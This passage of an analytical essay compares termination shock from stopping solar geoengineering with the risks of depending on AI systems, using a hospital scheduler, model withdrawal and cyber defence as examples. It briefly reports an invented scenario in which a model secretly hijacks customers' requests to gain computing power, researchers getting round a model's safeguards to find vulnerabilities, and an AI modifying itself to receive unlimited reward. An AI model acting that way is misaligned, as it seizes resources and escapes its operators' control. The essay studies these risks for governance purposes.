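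Some of this agreement may be harmless. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, possibly because the models learned from much of the same text. But two forecasters who gave every event a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any flaw in their reasoning. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that the amount of excess agreement researchers find depends on how they expect independent models to behave, and on which models and questions they compare. These studies measure ordinary mistakes, and a fault serious enough to justify a shutdown might be more or less widely shared.

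Choosing suppliers whose models give more varied answers may not protect the hospital. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that picking models whose answers differed more in meaning did not reduce shared failures, after controlling for an estimate of how similarly the models produce their answers. The market may also push hospitals towards the same product. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan, in which each organisation may seem to do best by adopting the same scoring rule, but the shared failures can leave society worse off.

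Planners who work by hand would not share a fault in the AI models, but they could share one in the hospital's rules, much as the human programmers in 1986 failed together more often than chance would predict. If the rules are unclear about which of two urgent patients goes first, people and software may misread them in the same way. Such a fault is easier to repair, because correcting the rules corrects every substitute at once.

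A fault in the models would be much harder to deal with, because every hospital that used them would have to return to manual work on the same day. A single hospital in trouble could borrow planners from its neighbours, but if two hundred hospitals stopped using the models together, none would have planners to spare.

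## The view that dependence should be limited until there is a way out

People who hold the middle position would use only as much of a technology as they could safely lose without warning, and would expand its use only once they had a way out. For example, a hospital that cannot borrow planners could get through an AI shutdown if it had never given the AI more work than its own planners could take back. Researchers have developed this idea furthest for solar geoengineering, where they have quantified it.

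### How much cooling could stop overnight

Kosugi (2011), in *Climate-Economy Modeling Considering Solar Radiation Management and Its Termination Risk*, proposed restricting SRM so that a sudden stop would never warm the planet by more than 0.2°C per decade. That rate comes from the German Advisory Council on Global Change and represents the fastest the planet can warm without unacceptable harm. Nobody can foresee what will end a programme, but people can estimate the damage in advance and limit it by using less SRM.

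Parker and Irvine turn the limit into an amount of cooling. About half of the response to a sudden change arrives within a decade, so if a programme supplying $C$ degrees of cooling stops overnight, the first decade brings about $C/2$ of extra warming:

$$\frac{C}{2}\le 0.2\quad\Rightarrow\quad C\le 0.4$$

The world could therefore stop roughly 0.4°C of cooling at once. This figure depends on physics and on what rate of warming is judged tolerable. In climate models, the rate of warming peaks at about 0.2°C per decade if countries cut emissions deeply, and at about 0.5°C per decade in an extreme high-emissions scenario. Accepting the higher rate would raise the threshold to 1°C.

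Kosugi's own rule is stricter because its 0.2°C limit covers warming from all causes, while Parker and Irvine count only the extra warming from stopping SRM. If greenhouse gases alone were warming the planet by 0.2°C per decade, Kosugi's rule would allow no SRM until emissions fell.

Kosugi tested the rule in DICE-2007, an economic model of climate policy. Without it, the cheapest course was to use as much SRM as the model allowed while industrial emissions rose steadily. Kosugi then required the climate to stay within the limits even if SRM stopped in any given decade. This capped the use of SRM, so industrial emissions had to fall to 20% of their 2005 level by 2085, and emissions cuts prevented more warming than SRM throughout.

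Above the threshold, the same limit means that phasing out each degree of cooling would take 50 years. At 0.5°C per decade it would take only 20 years, but Parker and Irvine note that most people regard that pace as dangerous.

### Temporary programmes and the cost of leaving

*A Temporary, Moderate and Responsive Scenario for Solar Geoengineering* (Keith and MacMartin, 2015) argues that many supposed features of SRM, including the need to continue it forever, come from the scenarios researchers choose. Most studies assume enough SRM to stop or reverse warming. The proposed alternative offsets only half of the growth in human influence on the climate, changes as people learn more, and eventually ends. In the paper's example, this delays 2°C of warming from 2055 to 2068, and 2.5°C by 32 years. Without carbon removal, the world eventually warms just as much, but people and ecosystems have longer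 to adapt.

Keith and MacMartin propose that operators who discover an unexpected harm should stop at once, phase the programme out, or keep spraying while they develop a substitute, depending on how bad the harm is. Stopping at once is less harmful if the programme is moderate.

However, a temporary programme can last more than a century. MacMartin, Caldeira and Keith (2014), in *Solar Geoengineering to Limit the Rate of Temperature Change*, simulated one that slowed warming from about 0.3°C to 0.1°C per decade. It had to run for 160 years under moderate emissions and nearly twice as long under higher ones. *Solar Radiation Modification: a multi-century commitment* (2021) gives 245 to 315 years for holding warming at 1.5°C if current climate policies last until 2100, even with large-scale carbon removal afterwards. The people who promise to end such a programme will die long before it is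 due to end. Irvine et al. (2012) point out that a phase-out of many decades also commits future generations.

Parker and Irvine report a more demanding condition from Kruger (2015), in *Dimensions of Geoengineering*. Kruger argues that nobody should deploy SRM without an exit plan in the form of very large-scale carbon removal, and that the cost of the removal is part of the cost of SRM. Parker and Irvine assume that a very large SRM programme would cost $12.5 billion a year to run after the initial outlay. If the exit meant removing 10 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year at $100 a tonne, a price chosen only for illustration, it would cost $1 trillion a year, or 80 times as much.

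Charging all of that to SRM would be unfair, because reversing warming would require carbon removal even without SRM. But under Kruger's accounting, governments can't call SRM cheap while leaving others to pay for ending it.

### Three rules for AI

The climate proposals suggest three rules for AI control systems: limit how much of an essential function depends on one system, test stopping the system before each expansion, and withdraw it no faster than the fallback can recover. The combination comes from the analogy, although writers on AI have proposed parts of it.

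The cap requires a limit on tolerable loss, as the SRM threshold does. British financial regulators already use a similar limit. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) explains that they make firms set an "impact tolerance", the most disruption that each important service can bear, and stay within it in severe but plausible scenarios. Shelby proposes extending these tolerances to AI failures and ranking each AI dependency by how critical it is and how easily the firm could replace it. A firm may have no rehearsed way to carry on without an AI system, even if the system is accurate, fair and well documented.

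For the imagined hospital, the analogy gives a simple formula. Suppose the hospital performs $D$ operations a week and the AI schedules a share $s$ of them, while planners schedule the rest. If the AI stopped, the planners could take on $B$ more operations a week, and the hospital could bear to postpone $L$. The fallback gap is $sD-B$, so the cap is

$$s\le\frac{L+B}{D}$$

If the hospital has 100 operations a week, of which the planners could take on 20 and another 10 could wait, the AI may schedule at most 30%. If several planners retire and the rest could take on only five, the cap falls to 15%. The SRM threshold changes little from year to year because it depends on how quickly the planet warms, but the hospital would have to keep recalculating its cap as staff and demand changed.

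To allow for a shared fault, the hospital should also count two products built on the same underlying model as one system and include only its own staff in $B$.

Under the second rule, the hospital might let the AI schedule 10% of operations, switch it off for a week, and move to 20% only if the planners coped. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) similarly requires that deployment never create dependencies that prevent safe rollback or emergency shutdown. If such a dependency already exists, people must restore the ability to shut the AI down before it takes any further actions that affect safety. This remedy comes too late for a hospital that already depends on its scheduler, because pausing the scheduler until the hospital can cope without it would itself cause the shock. Testing at every stage reveals the problem while the hospital can still cope with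 a pause.

Some steps are also harder to undo than others. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which deals with AI agents that modify themselves, recommends a tested recovery procedure and stricter controls on any action with irreversible effects. For the hospital, the nearest equivalents to such actions would be dismissing planners and closing a site. It should put off these steps for as long as possible, because it could switch the AI off in a minute but could not get the planners back that quickly.

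The third rule applies to a hospital that is already over its cap. If it has a gap of 60 operations a week, and each month of hiring and training lets the planners handle five more, closing the gap takes a year. This is the same calculation as dividing a degree of cooling by 0.2°C per decade. Engineers already do something similar on a small scale. *Intelligent Elastic Feature Fading* (2026) describes a method for gradually withdrawing individual inputs from a live AI model. Engineers first test how fast they can safely withdraw an input, and the process can pause or reverse automatically if performance suffers.

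If the hospital wants to remove its AI scheduler because the scheduler endangers patients, a year-long phase-out is a poor option. The cap on dependence matters most in this case, because a hospital that has stayed below it can switch the scheduler off immediately.

### Withdrawing a model after release

These rules are for organisations that use AI, but the company that supplies a model can also withdraw it. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gave an early and detailed account of how a developer could restrict or withdraw a model after finding it dangerous. The developer can block particular users, limit how often people use the model, remove some of its abilities, ban high-stakes uses or shut it down. It can also cap the number of users, or the number of applications that customers build on the model. These caps are close to the first rule, except that the paper presents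 them as a response to danger, while under the analogy they would apply from the start.

O'Brien and colleagues warn that withdrawing a model will become harder as more people depend on AI for more sensitive work. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model for science, after three days, before customers had built much on either. In some industries, shutting down a more established model could lead to deaths. They therefore want developers and safety-critical customers to agree on a fallback beforehand, such as an earlier model, ordinary software or human operators, and to write it into their contracts. They add that in some areas, such as decisions to launch nuclear weapons, relying on a fallback could be riskier than limiting the AI's role in the first place.

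They also propose keeping essential services connected while cutting off everyone else. In one invented scenario, people misuse a model to cause political instability and steal trade secrets, so the developer limits its use but exempts customers such as emergency services. The exemption works because the danger comes from other users. In another scenario, the model itself secretly hijacks customers' requests to gain computing power. The developer again exempts essential users at first, and about 15% of their requests keep getting unrelated answers until staff shut the model down completely. When the fault is in the model, an exemption leaves essential users exposed for longer than anyone else, and only a fallback can protect them.

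Later work has made withdrawal a more routine part of AI governance. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) includes these corrections in a wider set of overlapping defences. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that four suppliers have partly adopted such procedures. OpenAI, for example, documents advance notice and a transition period before it retires a model. That helps with a planned retirement, but the transition period might still be too short for the hospital to train planners.

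Customers also have work to do after a model is gone. *AI Debris* (2026) warns that dependencies in an organisation's workflow can outlast the model, and proposes a formal decommissioning protocol. It also warns against "paper compliance", where an organisation has the right documents but cannot act on them. A hospital with an exit plan but no practised planners would be an example.

### Is a small deployment worth having?

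One objection to a cap, that a deployment small enough to stop safely would do too little good, looks weak for SRM. Parker and Irvine point out that 2°C of warming rather than 1.5°C could mean significantly greater damage to coral reefs and tropical farming, along with worse heat waves. The first bit of cooling probably does the most good, because climate damage tends to grow faster than temperature. In Keith and MacMartin's example, SRM reduces the warming in 2070 by only 10%, but damage falls by about 20% if it grows with the square of the warming.

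Belaia, Moreno-Cruz and Keith (2021) also find that small amounts of SRM sharply reduce the cost of keeping warming to 2°C. But in their economic model, the best policy with SRM delays emissions cuts and uses less carbon removal, even though carbon removal eventually allows SRM to end. Even a well-run programme might therefore be slower to develop a way out, which is a reason to adopt an explicit rule like Kosugi's.

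The objection is stronger for AI because some benefits may appear only when one system controls everything. A scheduler that runs a third of the operating theatres cannot coordinate beds and nurses across the whole hospital, so the first 30% of the work might bring much less than 30% of the benefit.

But the hospital can raise its cap by paying for a better fallback. If its planners could take back the scheduling of 90 of the 100 operations, and the other 10 could wait, the formula would let the AI schedule all 100. Under Kruger's accounting, the cost of keeping the planners in practice would then count against the AI's savings. If the AI saved £2 million a year and keeping the planners in practice cost £500,000, the net saving would be £1.5 million. If it cost more than £2 million, the AI would save the hospital money only if the hospital gave up its way out.

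Small deployments also make testing safer. Parker and Irvine say scientists could study a few tenths of a degree of cooling from SRM, knowing that they could switch it off if they found unacceptable effects. But a small test may miss such effects. Keith and MacMartin acknowledge that it could take decades to separate the regional effects of SRM from natural variation in the weather.

AI has the same problem with rare faults. Suppose a scheduler makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 operations. At 10 operations a week, a hospital would see one about every 19 years, and could pass every stage of testing without noticing the fault. Two hundred hospitals using it at the same rate would together see about ten mistakes a year, so staged expansion would work much better if hospitals pooled their reports.

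### Would competition break the cap?

The other main objection is that somebody will always have a reason to exceed the cap. With SRM, the cap has to apply to the total cooling supplied by all countries. Five countries that each supplied 0.4°C of cooling would together supply about 2°C, and a war that stopped them all would cause a severe termination shock even though each had stayed within the cap. Keith and MacMartin avoid the problem by assuming a single planner who acts for the good of the world, which they admit is unrealistic.

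A hospital that capped its AI at 30% would face the competitive pressure that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. A regulator could relieve that pressure by applying the cap to every hospital, but it would have to look beyond individual contracts, because a hospital could buy four schedulers, give each a quarter of the work and appear to comply even if all four ran on the same model. Shelby notes that individual firms cannot see how far their sector depends on the same few suppliers, so somebody else would have to collect that information.

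The timing of a cap also matters. When most hospitals are below 30%, they would give up only future savings, and few patients would notice. Once most have passed 80%, enforcing the same cap would require years of hiring and training, and the hospitals and their suppliers would have strong reasons to fight it. A regulator that waited for proof of harm might find the cap much harder to impose.

Suppliers face similar pressure, since a company that withdraws a dangerous model may lose customers to a less careful rival. O'Brien and colleagues suggest an insurance pool, like those shipowners use, to cover some of a company's losses when it has to withdraw a model. The pool would need rules to stop companies from claiming its protection without paying their share. The pool would make suppliers more willing to withdraw a model, but hospitals would still need to pay for their own planners.

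## Calculating when a shutdown becomes too costly

A cap on dependence limits the damage from a stop but doesn't account for how likely the stop is. If a stop were almost impossible, a strict cap would give up years of benefits for very little protection. Two economic models of SRM published in 2026 include this probability, and they reach different conclusions about whether SRM is worth having.

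### Masked warming as a debt

Hartzmark and Shue (2026), in *The Geoengineering Put*, treat SRM as insurance that the world buys on credit. A put option is a contract that limits an investor's loss when a price falls, and SRM similarly limits climate damage by holding the temperature at a chosen level. The resulting "ecological debt", $E$, is the gap between the actual temperature and the temperature that the same carbon dioxide would produce without SRM.

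In their baseline, SRM starts once the world has warmed by 2°C, because some country is suffering so badly from the heat that it will act alone if necessary. The air then holds about 512 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide, compared with 427 ppm at the model's starting point. SRM keeps the temperature at 2°C from then on, so any further carbon dioxide adds to the debt instead of the heat. If SRM stops, the whole debt falls due at once, and the economy permanently loses this share of its productivity:

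$$\Gamma(E)=1-e^{-\Gamma_0E^{\beta}}$$

Here $\Gamma_0$ sets the size of the loss and $\beta$ sets how steeply it rises. At the baseline values of 0.0498 and 2.5, stopping SRM destroys about 1% of productivity when it is masking 0.5°C of warming, and 12.5% when it is masking 1.5°C. Tripling the masked warming therefore makes the loss about twelve times as large, and the renewed heat does further harm. Nobody has measured such a loss. Hartzmark and Shue chose the 12.5% figure themselves and regard it as pessimistic.

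They give the programme a 0.5% chance of stopping each year, which means an average life of 200 years, and assume that nobody ever restarts it, although Parker and Irvine's case depends mainly on a restart. SRM still produces a net benefit. Its availability is worth as much as a permanent rise in everyone's consumption of 0.015%, judged from today, or 0.193%, judged from the moment SRM begins. The gain looks small from today because the world may never need SRM. On average, cheap fusion power arrives after 40 years in the model and cheap large-scale carbon removal after 50, often before warming reaches 2°C.

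The result holds under many different assumptions. SRM still raises welfare if a stop does twice as much damage, if the chance of a stop rises with the amount of cooling, or if governments tax carbon at only half the ideal rate.

But repaying the debt is slow. Hartzmark and Shue assume that carbon removal is limited to 15 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 1.92 ppm. Getting from 650 ppm back to 512 ppm would take 72 years even if all emissions ended, and a programme with a 0.5% chance of stopping each year has about a 70% chance of lasting that long. In the full model, the chance of repaying the debt from 650 ppm before a stop is 64% if both new technologies are already available and 47% if neither is.

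Carbon removal can also lead to more emissions. By making extra carbon less harmful, it lowers the ideal carbon tax, and people burn more fossil fuel. Without fusion, the new emissions cancel out the removal at around 644 ppm, and the debt stops shrinking.

### When the speed of warming does the damage

Estrada, Bastien-Olvera and colleagues (2026), in *Economic assessment of SRM under socio-political and geophysical tipping dynamics*, reach a much less favourable verdict. Their model includes ordinary climate damage, which grows with the square of the warming. It also includes catastrophes, such as the collapse of a major Atlantic current, which become more likely the faster the planet warms. The probability of catastrophe is

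$$\omega=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2(\delta-8)}}$$

where $\delta$ is the fastest warming so far, as a multiple of a "safe" rate of 0.015°C a year. The probability is about 2% at six times the safe rate, 50% at eight times and 98% at ten times. It never falls again during the century, because a collapsed system may not recover when the warming slows down.

The risk therefore depends heavily on how long the transition takes. Suppose a stop released 1.5°C of masked warming over five years. The planet would warm by 0.3°C a year, 20 times the safe rate, and catastrophe would be almost certain. If the same warming took 20 years, the rate would be five times the safe one and the probability of catastrophe only about 0.2%, not counting the warming that greenhouse gases were causing anyway.

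Estrada and colleagues compare a world with very high emissions and no SRM to one that starts SRM in 2020 and masks 2.13°C of warming by 2100. If SRM continues without interruption, it cuts total discounted damage by about 55%. If it stops in 2030, when it has masked only 0.4°C, the damage is 15% greater than without SRM. If it stops in 2050, with 1°C masked, the damage is more than four times as great, even though the masked warming takes 15 years to return.

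They find SRM worthwhile without emissions cuts only if its yearly chance of failure is below about 0.5%. If the masked warming takes 20 years to return, the limit rises to 4.5%.

### Why the worst failure rate is in the middle

A small yearly risk adds up over a long programme. If the chance of a stop is $p$ each year, the chance of at least one stop in $n$ years is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The chance of stopping within a century is about 10% when $p$ is 0.1%, 39% when it is 0.5% and 63% when it is 1%. Hartzmark and Shue's programme has an average life of 200 years, which corresponds to a $p$ of 0.5%, so it has roughly a two in five chance of stopping within 100 years.

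One might expect the harm to keep rising with $p$, but Estrada and colleagues find that it peaks when the chance of failure is around 3% a year. A programme that fails more often tends to fail early, before it has masked much warming. A much safer programme may never fail at all. The formula shows the effect if one splits the 80 years from 2020 to 2100 into an early period of 30 years and a late one of 50:

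| Yearly chance of a stop | Chance of any stop in 80 years | Chance that the first stop comes after year 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 33% | 19% |
| 3% | 91% | 31% |
| 10% | nearly 100% | 4% |

A programme with a 3% yearly risk will probably fail, and often lasts long enough to build up a large debt first. A partial safety improvement, such as reducing the yearly risk from 10% to 3%, could therefore increase the expected harm. The 10% programme is still a bad idea, since it seldom lasts long enough to do much good.

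### Where the two models part

Both studies consider a 0.5% yearly chance of a stop, which one uses as its baseline and the other places near the limit of what is tolerable. They differ more at higher risks. With their baseline loss curve, Hartzmark and Shue find that SRM raises welfare even if programmes last only 25 years on average, which is a 4% yearly chance of a stop. Estrada and colleagues put 4% close to the worst case unless the transition is very slow.

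The new technologies do not appear to be the explanation, even though only Hartzmark and Shue include them. When they remove both technologies, the gain from SRM rises from 0.015% to 0.22%, because the world then needs the cooling more.

The severity of a stop is a better explanation. At 800 ppm without SRM, the world would be about 3.5°C warmer than before industrialisation. Hartzmark and Shue's stop would destroy 12.5% of productivity at that point. Under Estrada and colleagues' formula, a catastrophe at the same temperature would destroy about 45% of world output. The formula sets the loss at 25% for 3°C and raises it with the fourth power of the temperature. It has no upper limit and would pass 100% of world output at about 4.2°C, so it probably overstates the damage in the hottest scenarios. Hartzmark and Shue do not account separately for the speed of warming, so they cannot show how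 much a slow exit would help.

The amount of warming that SRM masks also matters. Hartzmark and Shue assume a worldwide carbon tax that matches the harm from emissions, which they admit is optimistic, while Estrada and colleagues' main case has no emissions cuts. When Estrada and colleagues add cuts from 2030, SRM becomes worthwhile across most of the range they test, unless the masked warming returns in less than five years. With those cuts and only 0.3°C of cooling from SRM, SRM increases the risk in about 10% of the combinations of failure rate and transition length, compared with 96% when it supplies 2°C of cooling and there are no cuts.

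Hartzmark and Shue also find that a large debt can leave a world with SRM worse off than one with the same carbon dioxide that never used it. In their model, this happens above 831 ppm, when SRM masks about 1.6°C of warming. Welfare can also be lower from the start if programmes last only 25 years and a stop does more damage at moderate levels of debt.

The remaining disagreement is political. Hartzmark and Shue expect governments to protect a programme more carefully as the debt grows. Estrada and colleagues reply in effect that a world which turns to SRM because it could not cooperate on emissions would probably run SRM badly too, so their model does not allow the failure rate to improve. Neither study tests its assumption. The exact thresholds deserve little trust, because Estrada and colleagues call their damage function "heuristic" and Hartzmark and Shue call many of their parameters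 poorly understood. The case for keeping the debt small is stronger because it holds under both sets of assumptions.

### Does reliable AI allow a larger gap?

A reliable AI system could also lead to a larger fallback gap, since people who never have to work without it get no practice at doing so. An example with invented numbers shows when this would matter.

Suppose the imagined hospital's planners can schedule 100 operations a week by hand. The AI system raises this to 140, and the hospital takes on enough patients to fill the extra places. The planners keep their jobs but stop scheduling by hand, and the number of operations they could schedule without the system falls by 10% a year. After five years it is $100\times0.9^5$, or about 59. If the system were then switched off, the hospital would lose 81 of its 140 weekly operations, or 58%.

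Half of this loss would occur even if the planners' skills had not faded. After a stop on the first day, the hospital would lose 29% of its operations, because planners in full practice could arrange only 100 of the 140. If regular drills kept the planners able to arrange 90, the hospital would lose 36% after a stop at five years. The drills prevent most of the loss from lack of practice, but the hospital could deal with the extra demand only by employing more planners or accepting fewer patients. The 10% rate is a guess, and only studies of people who have stopped practising can show whether it is realistic.

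Suppose one version of the system fails for a week every five years, and another fails for a week every 50 years. Suppose also that each failure brings the planners fully back into practice, an assumption that favors the less reliable version. Over 50 years, the less reliable version fails ten times, and the hospital loses 81 operations each time, or 810 in all. The more reliable version fails once, when the planners have forgotten almost everything, and the hospital loses nearly all of that week's 140 operations. The hospital loses far fewer operations with the more reliable version because it can't lose more than 140 in a week.

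The answer changes if some operations matter much more than others. Suppose 50 of the 140 are emergencies. With the less reliable version, the planners can always arrange at least 59 operations, so patients wait longer for new hips but every emergency patient has surgery. With the more reliable version, the planners' capacity drops below 50 in the seventh year, and a failure after that could kill people. By the time this version fails, they can arrange almost nothing, and nearly 50 emergency patients go without surgery.

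Greater reliability is therefore dangerous if harm jumps when the fallback falls below some critical level, much as, in Estrada and colleagues' work, catastrophes become likely above a critical speed of warming. The hospital doesn't need to buy unreliable software to avoid this danger, because drills give the planners the same practice as a failure would, on a date the hospital chooses and with the AI system ready to resume if they struggle.

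### Keeping a system one would never have installed

An operator should stop a system when the expected harm of continuing exceeds the cost of stopping. In the hospital example, one can count both in operations. Let $H$ be the weekly harm from the system's faults, expressed as the number of successful operations that would make up for it. If staff only suspect a fault, $H$ is the harm it would do multiplied by the probability that it exists. If the planners could arrange $M$ operations a week, the hospital should stop the system when

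$$H>140-M$$

The right-hand side is the fallback gap.

Suppose the system has a fault with $H=60$. If the hospital knew this before buying, it would refuse, because 140 operations minus 60 leaves the equivalent of 80, fewer than the 100 the planners can arrange. But if the fault were discovered after five years, the planners could arrange only 59, and the hospital would keep the system. Both decisions would be rational. The same reversal happens for any harm between 40 and 81. If drills had kept the planners able to arrange 90, the range would shrink to between 40 and 50, and the hospital would switch this system off.

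The world in Hartzmark and Shue's model is in the same position above 831 ppm. It would be better off if nobody had ever started SRM, but by their formula, stopping would permanently cut productivity by about 15%, so people would have strong reason to continue.

The hospital has a better option if it looks beyond the coming week. Suppose retraining would steadily bring the planners from 59 operations back to 100 over two years. The hospital could start retraining now and run the faulty system for about another year, until the planners could arrange more than 80. Stopping would then be an improvement from the first day. An operator that compared only the current week's operations would never start retraining and would keep the system indefinitely.

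This calculation treats the harm as steady. If the fault might instead cause one disaster that the hospital could not recover from, waiting a year would risk that disaster, and an average number of operations would be a poor way to judge whether to wait.

The incentive to retrain may also come late. In Hartzmark and Shue's model, SRM makes developing carbon removal less profitable until carbon dioxide reaches 706 ppm, by which point SRM is masking more than 1°C of warming. Similarly, a hospital that judged training by its immediate value would neglect it while the gap was small, even though training would be quickest then. Once the planners had recovered, managers might feel safe enough to accept more patients, which would widen the gap again.

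### Where the comparison fails

An operator can shut down one part of an AI system and leave the rest running, whereas both climate models assume that a shutdown ends all the cooling, either at once or over several years. If the fault in the hospital's system affected only how it ranked the 50 emergencies, the planners could take over those and leave the other 90 operations to the AI. The planners can handle 59 operations, so the hospital would lose none.

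O'Brien and colleagues note that restricting an AI model is less likely to break customers' applications than shutting it down. Even a withdrawal by government order can be partial. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers that June but left its other models running. A partial stop helps little when the same fault affects every model, or when the parts of a system depend on one another so closely that nobody can remove just one.

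The hospital also needs only about two years to rebuild its fallback, while clearing the climate debt from 650 ppm takes at least 72 years in Hartzmark and Shue's model. A long AI phase-out therefore more often reflects poor preparation than a physical limit. The exception would be a world like the one in *The Economics of p(doom)*, where people have lost the machines as well as the skills.

The most important difference is in what determines the chance of a stop. Both climate models mostly set it from outside, as a fixed number or a simple function of the amount of cooling. With AI, it depends heavily on the system's own faults. The order against Fable 5 came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers. Anthropic says the researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. *The Economics of p(doom)* considers more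 exotic faults. An AI might modify itself to receive unlimited reward without doing its job, or it might expect the future to go badly and switch itself off.

A hidden fault would make the formula $1-(1-p)^n$ less reliable, because the formula assumes the same independent risk every year. The fault might leave an AI system running smoothly for ten years and then make a stop almost certain on the day somebody found it, so ten years without a stop would be little evidence that the eleventh would be safe.

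A dangerous system is both more harmful to keep and more likely to stop. Hartzmark and Shue acknowledge that their model leaves out harm from the programme while it is running, even though such harm is one reason people might end it. In their model, SRM is more valuable when it is less likely to stop. For an AI system, a low rate of stops might mean that the operator had repaired the system's faults, or had become too dependent on it to act on them.

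### Cyber defence as a mask

The hospital's gap comes from a weaker fallback and higher demand. In cyber defence, the threat that the AI system holds back can also grow, so cyber defence is the closest AI equivalent to SRM.

Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers run software that security teams designed to test their own defences, using cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. They exploit familiar weaknesses, but they search more thoroughly and much faster. They can now find a forgotten digital key in minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years.

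Those unrepaired weaknesses are the closest thing to an ecological debt. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, blames the coming danger on vulnerabilities that organisations have "tolerated for far too long". They did little harm while finding them took an expert's time, but AI has made them easy to find.

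Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a bank's ordinary protections would let through 20 serious intrusions a year, and that this number grows by half every year as attackers improve. An AI system blocks all but five each year, so the bank's managers may conclude that the danger is stable. After five years, the ordinary protections alone would let through about 152 a year, so switching the system off would expose the bank to about 30 times as many intrusions as it was used to.

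Whether AI masks the problem or solves it depends on how defenders use it. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, a post by Britain's AI Security Institute about joint work with the NCSC, lists both hardening systems and detecting threats as uses of AI. Detection is like spraying particles, because it protects the bank only while it is running. Hardening is more like removing carbon dioxide, because a repaired flaw stays repaired after the AI stops. If repairs closed off four fifths of the attackers' routes, the bank would face about 30 intrusions after a shutdown instead of 152. The repairs would have to continue, though, because new software brings new flaws.

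Defenders are already making such repairs on a large scale. Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model* reports that Mozilla used an Anthropic model to find 271 vulnerabilities, which it fixed in one version of its Firefox browser. If Mozilla lost access to the model, those repairs would remain.

A shutdown can also hurt defenders more than attackers. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, dozens of security experts signed an open letter warning that the restrictions could slow the people who find and fix flaws. Attackers who used open models lost nothing, just as carbon dioxide stays in the air when aerosol spraying ends. But the same model can help attackers too, so the decision rule should also count the harm of leaving it available. The episode was a poor test of termination shock because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, and few defenders could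 have come to depend on it.

For now, the fallback in cyber defence looks fairly good. The NCSC says ordinary security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen, and Martin reports that David Chismon, one of the NCSC's technology chiefs, has warned that autonomous AI defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. A bank that keeps its software up to date and controls its passwords and keys would therefore still have most of its protection if its AI tools disappeared.

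That could change as the tools improve. Goldfarb (2026), in *Is AI Making Us Worse at Cybersecurity?*, worries that security teams who rely too much on AI could lose the critical thinking they need when an incident has no playbook. The article is an opinion column and doesn't measure this effect, but if Goldfarb is right, the threat would grow while teams became less able to respond without AI.

Unlike carbon dioxide, attackers can also choose when to act. They have more reason to disable the defence themselves as the bank comes to depend on it, so the chance of a stop may rise with the size of the gap. A hospital can announce the week of a drill in which its planners will take over, but a bank that announced when its AI defence would be off would be telling attackers when to strike. It would have to practise in secret, on a copy of its network, or on one small part at a time.

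## Whether people keep the ability to work without AI

The assumption that the hospital's planners would lose 10% of their ability to work by hand each year matters a lot. If skills last for decades without practice, a hospital could close most of its fallback gap by hiring, but if they fade within months, it could lose its fallback before anyone tested it.

Workers' skills can fade, but an institution can also lose the ability to work without AI when it loses its experienced staff and the procedures they followed, even if those people keep their skills. And when AI builds a system, people may never learn how it works. Researchers have studied learners fairly often, experienced workers seldom, and whole institutions hardly at all.

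### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why people who supervise a machine may struggle to take over from it. Designers automate what they can and leave the hardest cases to the operators. Otherwise, the operators watch a machine that nearly always works, so their manual skills deteriorate. Yet they have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual.

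A hospital planner might see only the cases the AI cannot handle, such as two emergencies that need the same operating theatre. To resolve the clash well, the planner has to know how the rest of the day is scheduled, and people learn that by drawing up ordinary theatre lists.

Bainbridge also pointed out that the first supervisors of an automated plant have usually run it by hand, while their successors have not. Automation can therefore look safe for a generation because it relies on skills that operators no longer learn on the job. The most successful systems may need the most spending on training, because operators rarely have to step in. Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift or practice in a simulator, though a simulator can't reproduce unforeseen faults.

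### A model in which skill collapses

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, turned a similar idea into equations. Human skill, $H$, runs from 0 to 1, and $D$ is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI:

$$\frac{dH}{dt}=\alpha(H+\varepsilon)(1-H)(1-D)-\beta HD$$

The first term is learning. People learn only from the tasks they still do themselves, and they learn faster if they already have some skill. The small constant $\varepsilon$ lets someone with no skill make a slow start. The second term is forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more. A second equation describes delegation:

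$$\frac{dD}{dt}=\gamma(K-H)D(1-D)+\delta D(1-D)\bar D$$

Here $K$ is the AI's ability as a fraction of an expert's, and $\bar D$ is how much everyone else delegates. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when their peers delegate. Delegating erodes their skill, which makes the AI even better relative to them.

In simulations of 100 people, skill stays above 0.8 when $K$ is below 0.8. It drops to 0.59 when $K$ is 0.85, to 0.16 at 0.9 and to 0.05 at 0.95. A small improvement in the AI can therefore cause a collapse in human skill. Park and colleagues put the threshold at about 0.85 and estimate from benchmark scores that GPT-4 reached it in March 2023, though they note that benchmarks may overstate real competence.

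Nobody has observed this threshold. The equations alone have a tipping point at $K=1$. The lower figure appears only when the simulation adds random variation, which pushes some people into heavy delegation early.

Recovery starts slowly because people learn more slowly when they have little skill to build on. With the model's standard values ($\alpha=0.05$, $\beta=0.03$, $\varepsilon=0.01$), someone with full skill who delegates everything loses half of it in about 23 time units. Someone who has fallen to 1% of full skill and resumes doing everything by hand would reach only about 5% after 23 units, and would need about 78 to reach 50%.

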